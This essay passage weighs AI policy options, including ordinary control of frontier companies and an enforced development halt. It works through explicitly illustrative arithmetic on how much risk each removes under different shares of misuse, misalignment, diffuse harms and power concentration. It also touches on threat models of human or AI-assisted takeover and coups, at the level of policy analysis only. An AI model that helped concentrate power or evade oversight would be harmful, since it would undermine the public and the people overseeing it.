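Some specialists now put more emphasis on the risk that people use AI to take over. In February 2026, before a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, 59 attendees said where the field should direct more or less effort. Of these, 73% wanted more effort on human takeovers, while the average answer on misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, so beliefs about timing probably also affect how much weight people give each risk. But respondents may want more effort on a risk simply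 because they think others have neglected it. The organisers had also invited a fairly like-minded group, and one critic objected that widely read memos at the meeting had promoted the topic of human takeovers.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories are useful for adding up the total risk, but the result depends on how much weight each one gets, and the surveys are consistent with a very wide range of weights.

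### A worked example

Suppose that control of the companies removes 40% of the harm from misuse. This matches the earlier example of attackers who switch to open-weight models, if a little over a third of those blocked find another model. Suppose it also removes 20% of the harm from misalignment and accidents, because inspectors can stop careless work but can't supply missing knowledge. It removes none of the diffuse harms, such as people's gradual loss of economic influence, and it adds 10% to the harm from power concentration, because regulators gain authority and established companies gain protection. An enforced halt has the same assumed effects, except that it removes 70% of the harm from misalignment and accidents.

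All of these numbers are illustrative. The shares below are in the order misuse, misalignment and accidents, diffuse harms, power concentration:

| Shares of total risk | Removed by ordinary control | Removed with an enforced halt |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly misalignment and accidents: 15/60/10/15 | 16.5% | 46.5% |
| Mostly misuse: 50/25/10/15 | 23.5% | 36% |
| Mostly power concentration: 15/25/10/50 | 6% | 18.5% |

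For example, the first result is 0.15 × 40 + 0.60 × 20 + 0.10 × 0 − 0.15 × 10 = 16.5. The rough shares from the Delphi study would give 14.5% for ordinary control.

In this example, the policy is almost four times as useful to someone who worries mainly about misuse as to someone who worries mainly about power. Ordinary control leaves at least three quarters of the risk in every row. Even control that ended all misuse, misalignment and accidents but left power concentration unchanged would remove only 75% of the risk in the first two rows and 40% in the third.

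Each fraction affects the total in proportion to the share of the risk it applies to, so raising the fraction of misalignment and accidents removed by 10 points adds 6 points to the total in the first row but only 2.5 in the others. People also know least about this fraction. The AI Futures Project's worked example, in which strict outside assessment lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, implies a fraction of about 47%. If the fraction is 47% instead of 20%, ordinary control removes about 32.5% of the risk in the first row, nearly double the earlier figure. A pessimist who thinks the best known methods will fail however carefully companies apply them would put the fraction near zero, and the total would be only 4.5%.

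In the third row, control does more harm than good if it increases the harm from power concentration by more than 22%. The threshold is 120% in the first row, so a person with those weights can accept a fairly heavy-handed regulator.

A halt could greatly increase or reduce the harm from power concentration. Governments would need inspectors in data centres and authority over research, which somebody could abuse. But a halt would stop companies from building the more capable systems that could replace soldiers and officials in a coup. In the third row, a halt would remove only 8.5% of the total if it increased the harm from power concentration by 30%, and 38.5% if it reduced that harm by 30%. People who worry most about power therefore can't tell whether to support a halt until they know who would enforce it and how.

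The figures for the halt also assume that it succeeds. A failed attempt could be worse than ordinary regulation, for example if companies rushed to finish their models before the ban began. Suppose that failure leaves the harm from misalignment and accidents as it was without any control, and changes nothing else. Trying for a halt then beats ordinary control only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

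p × 70% > 20%

so p must be above about 29%. This is true for all three sets of shares, because the two policies differ only in what they do about misalignment and accidents. Two people with completely different priorities should therefore agree on the necessary odds, provided that they agree about the fractions. The threshold would be higher if enforcing the halt might start a war, a danger that the example leaves out.

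### Who would choose which inputs

Supporters of compute governance would probably attribute a large share of the total risk to misuse, since rules for developers and cloud companies can make misuse harder. They might also expect security standards and tests to do more about misalignment than in the example. Most would admit that giving a regulator more power carries some danger, but would think good design can keep it small.

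An advocate of a halt would attribute most of the total risk to misalignment and expect inspections to reduce it very little, because a company can't follow safety methods that nobody has invented. On those assumptions, a halt looks several times as valuable as ordinary control.

Supporters of open development would estimate that this control reaches only a small fraction of misuse risk, because attackers can switch to other models and defenders need open ones. They would also expect licences and secrecy to strengthen the leading companies. Ball, who favours light regulation, wrote in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the additional risk, but that this could change with later models.

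People most concerned with power would begin with the third set of shares, but they don't have to oppose control. Compulsory reports on unreleased models and internal compute, for example, restrict the same companies and could make a coup harder if several independent bodies see the reports.

The following table gives invented inputs for each position, in the same order as before. Real members of each group would argue about every input.

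| Position | Shares | Fractions removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of compute governance | 50/25/10/15 | 50/30/0/−5 | 32% |
| Advocate of a halt, on ordinary control | 15/60/10/15 | 40/5/0/−10 | 7.5% |
| Advocate of a halt, on a successful halt | 15/60/10/15 | 40/70/0/−10 | 46.5% |
| Defender of open development | 25/10/25/40 | 15/10/0/−30 | −7% |
| Person most concerned with power, on a single regulator | 15/25/10/50 | 40/20/0/−10 | 6% |
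| Same person, on control with checks on officials | 15/25/10/50 | 40/20/0/20 | 21% |

The supporter of compute governance and the defender of open development disagree about both the shares and the fractions, but their disagreement about the fractions affects the result more. If the defender adopted the supporter's shares but kept their own fractions, the result would rise from −7% to 5.5%. If they instead adopted the supporter's fractions and kept their own shares, it would rise to 13.5%. At least with these numbers, the two would learn more from evidence about a rule's effects, such as how many blocked attackers switch to another model, than from another survey about which risk is worst.

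People who agree that the danger of AI comes from humans rather than machines can still disagree about policy. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments of AI optimists and pessimists, eight optimists argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so the real danger is people misusing them. Seven pessimists feared that a few organizations or states would use concentrated AI to monitor and control whole populations. Safeguards run by a few large companies could protect against the misuse that worries the optimists but increase the danger that worries the pessimists.

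### Whether few actors make AI risk easier to reduce

People sometimes argue that AI risk should be easier to reduce than biological or climate risk because few actors are involved. A handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they depend on even fewer chip manufacturers. By contrast, almost every household and business causes some greenhouse gas emissions, and dangerous pathogens can emerge from nature or any of a large number of laboratories.

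Ball notes that governments can observe frontier development relatively easily, because a small number of firms do it, and that they wouldn't need to expand their own capacity much first. But he doesn't expect any system to achieve absolute control over all AI development, because smaller developers quickly gain the same capabilities and are much harder for governments to see.

The experts in the Delphi study also seem to support the argument. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they gave high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers. But the study defined responsibility as a combination of the duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, and a developer may have a clear duty to prevent misalignment without knowing how. Saeri and colleagues also conclude that safeguards on models can't resolve problems such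 as inequality and the concentration of power, which come partly from the structure of markets. Providers of chips, cloud services and data received comparatively low responsibility. This somewhat weakens the case for governing AI through compute, although the study grouped compute companies with data companies.

The number of actors affects how easily a government can give an order, but the benefit also depends on how much of the harm the order reaches and whether anyone knows how to obey it safely. Suppose a carbon tax covers three quarters of a country's emissions and cuts those by a third. It has to influence millions of people, but it removes 25% of the country's emissions, which is a larger proportion than ordinary control of AI companies removes of the risk in any row of the worked example. The tax figures, like those in the worked example, are invented, and they show only that a policy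 with many targets can achieve more than one with few. The tax can do so because people already know how to reduce emissions, for example by insulating a house or replacing a coal plant.

The ozone layer is a better precedent for the optimistic view. A fairly small number of chemical companies made the gases that were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase down the worst of them. Having few producers helped a great deal, but so did the companies' ability to develop substitutes for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Frontier developers have a similar technical remedy for the theft of model weights, but nothing as reliable for misalignment.

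The comparison with biological risk is also complicated by overlap between the two categories. A pandemic that somebody starts with help from an AI model belongs to both, and the best protection against it may be to check orders for synthetic DNA, which requires no control over AI companies.

The claim that having few actors makes AI risk easier to reduce therefore holds only for the risks that control reaches. It is most convincing for stolen weights, misuse of hosted models and preventable laboratory accidents. It holds for misalignment if governments can enforce a halt or if researchers find methods that a regulator can require. It fails for the diffuse harms. The risk that a few people will gain too much power may be harder to reduce when there are only a few companies to control.
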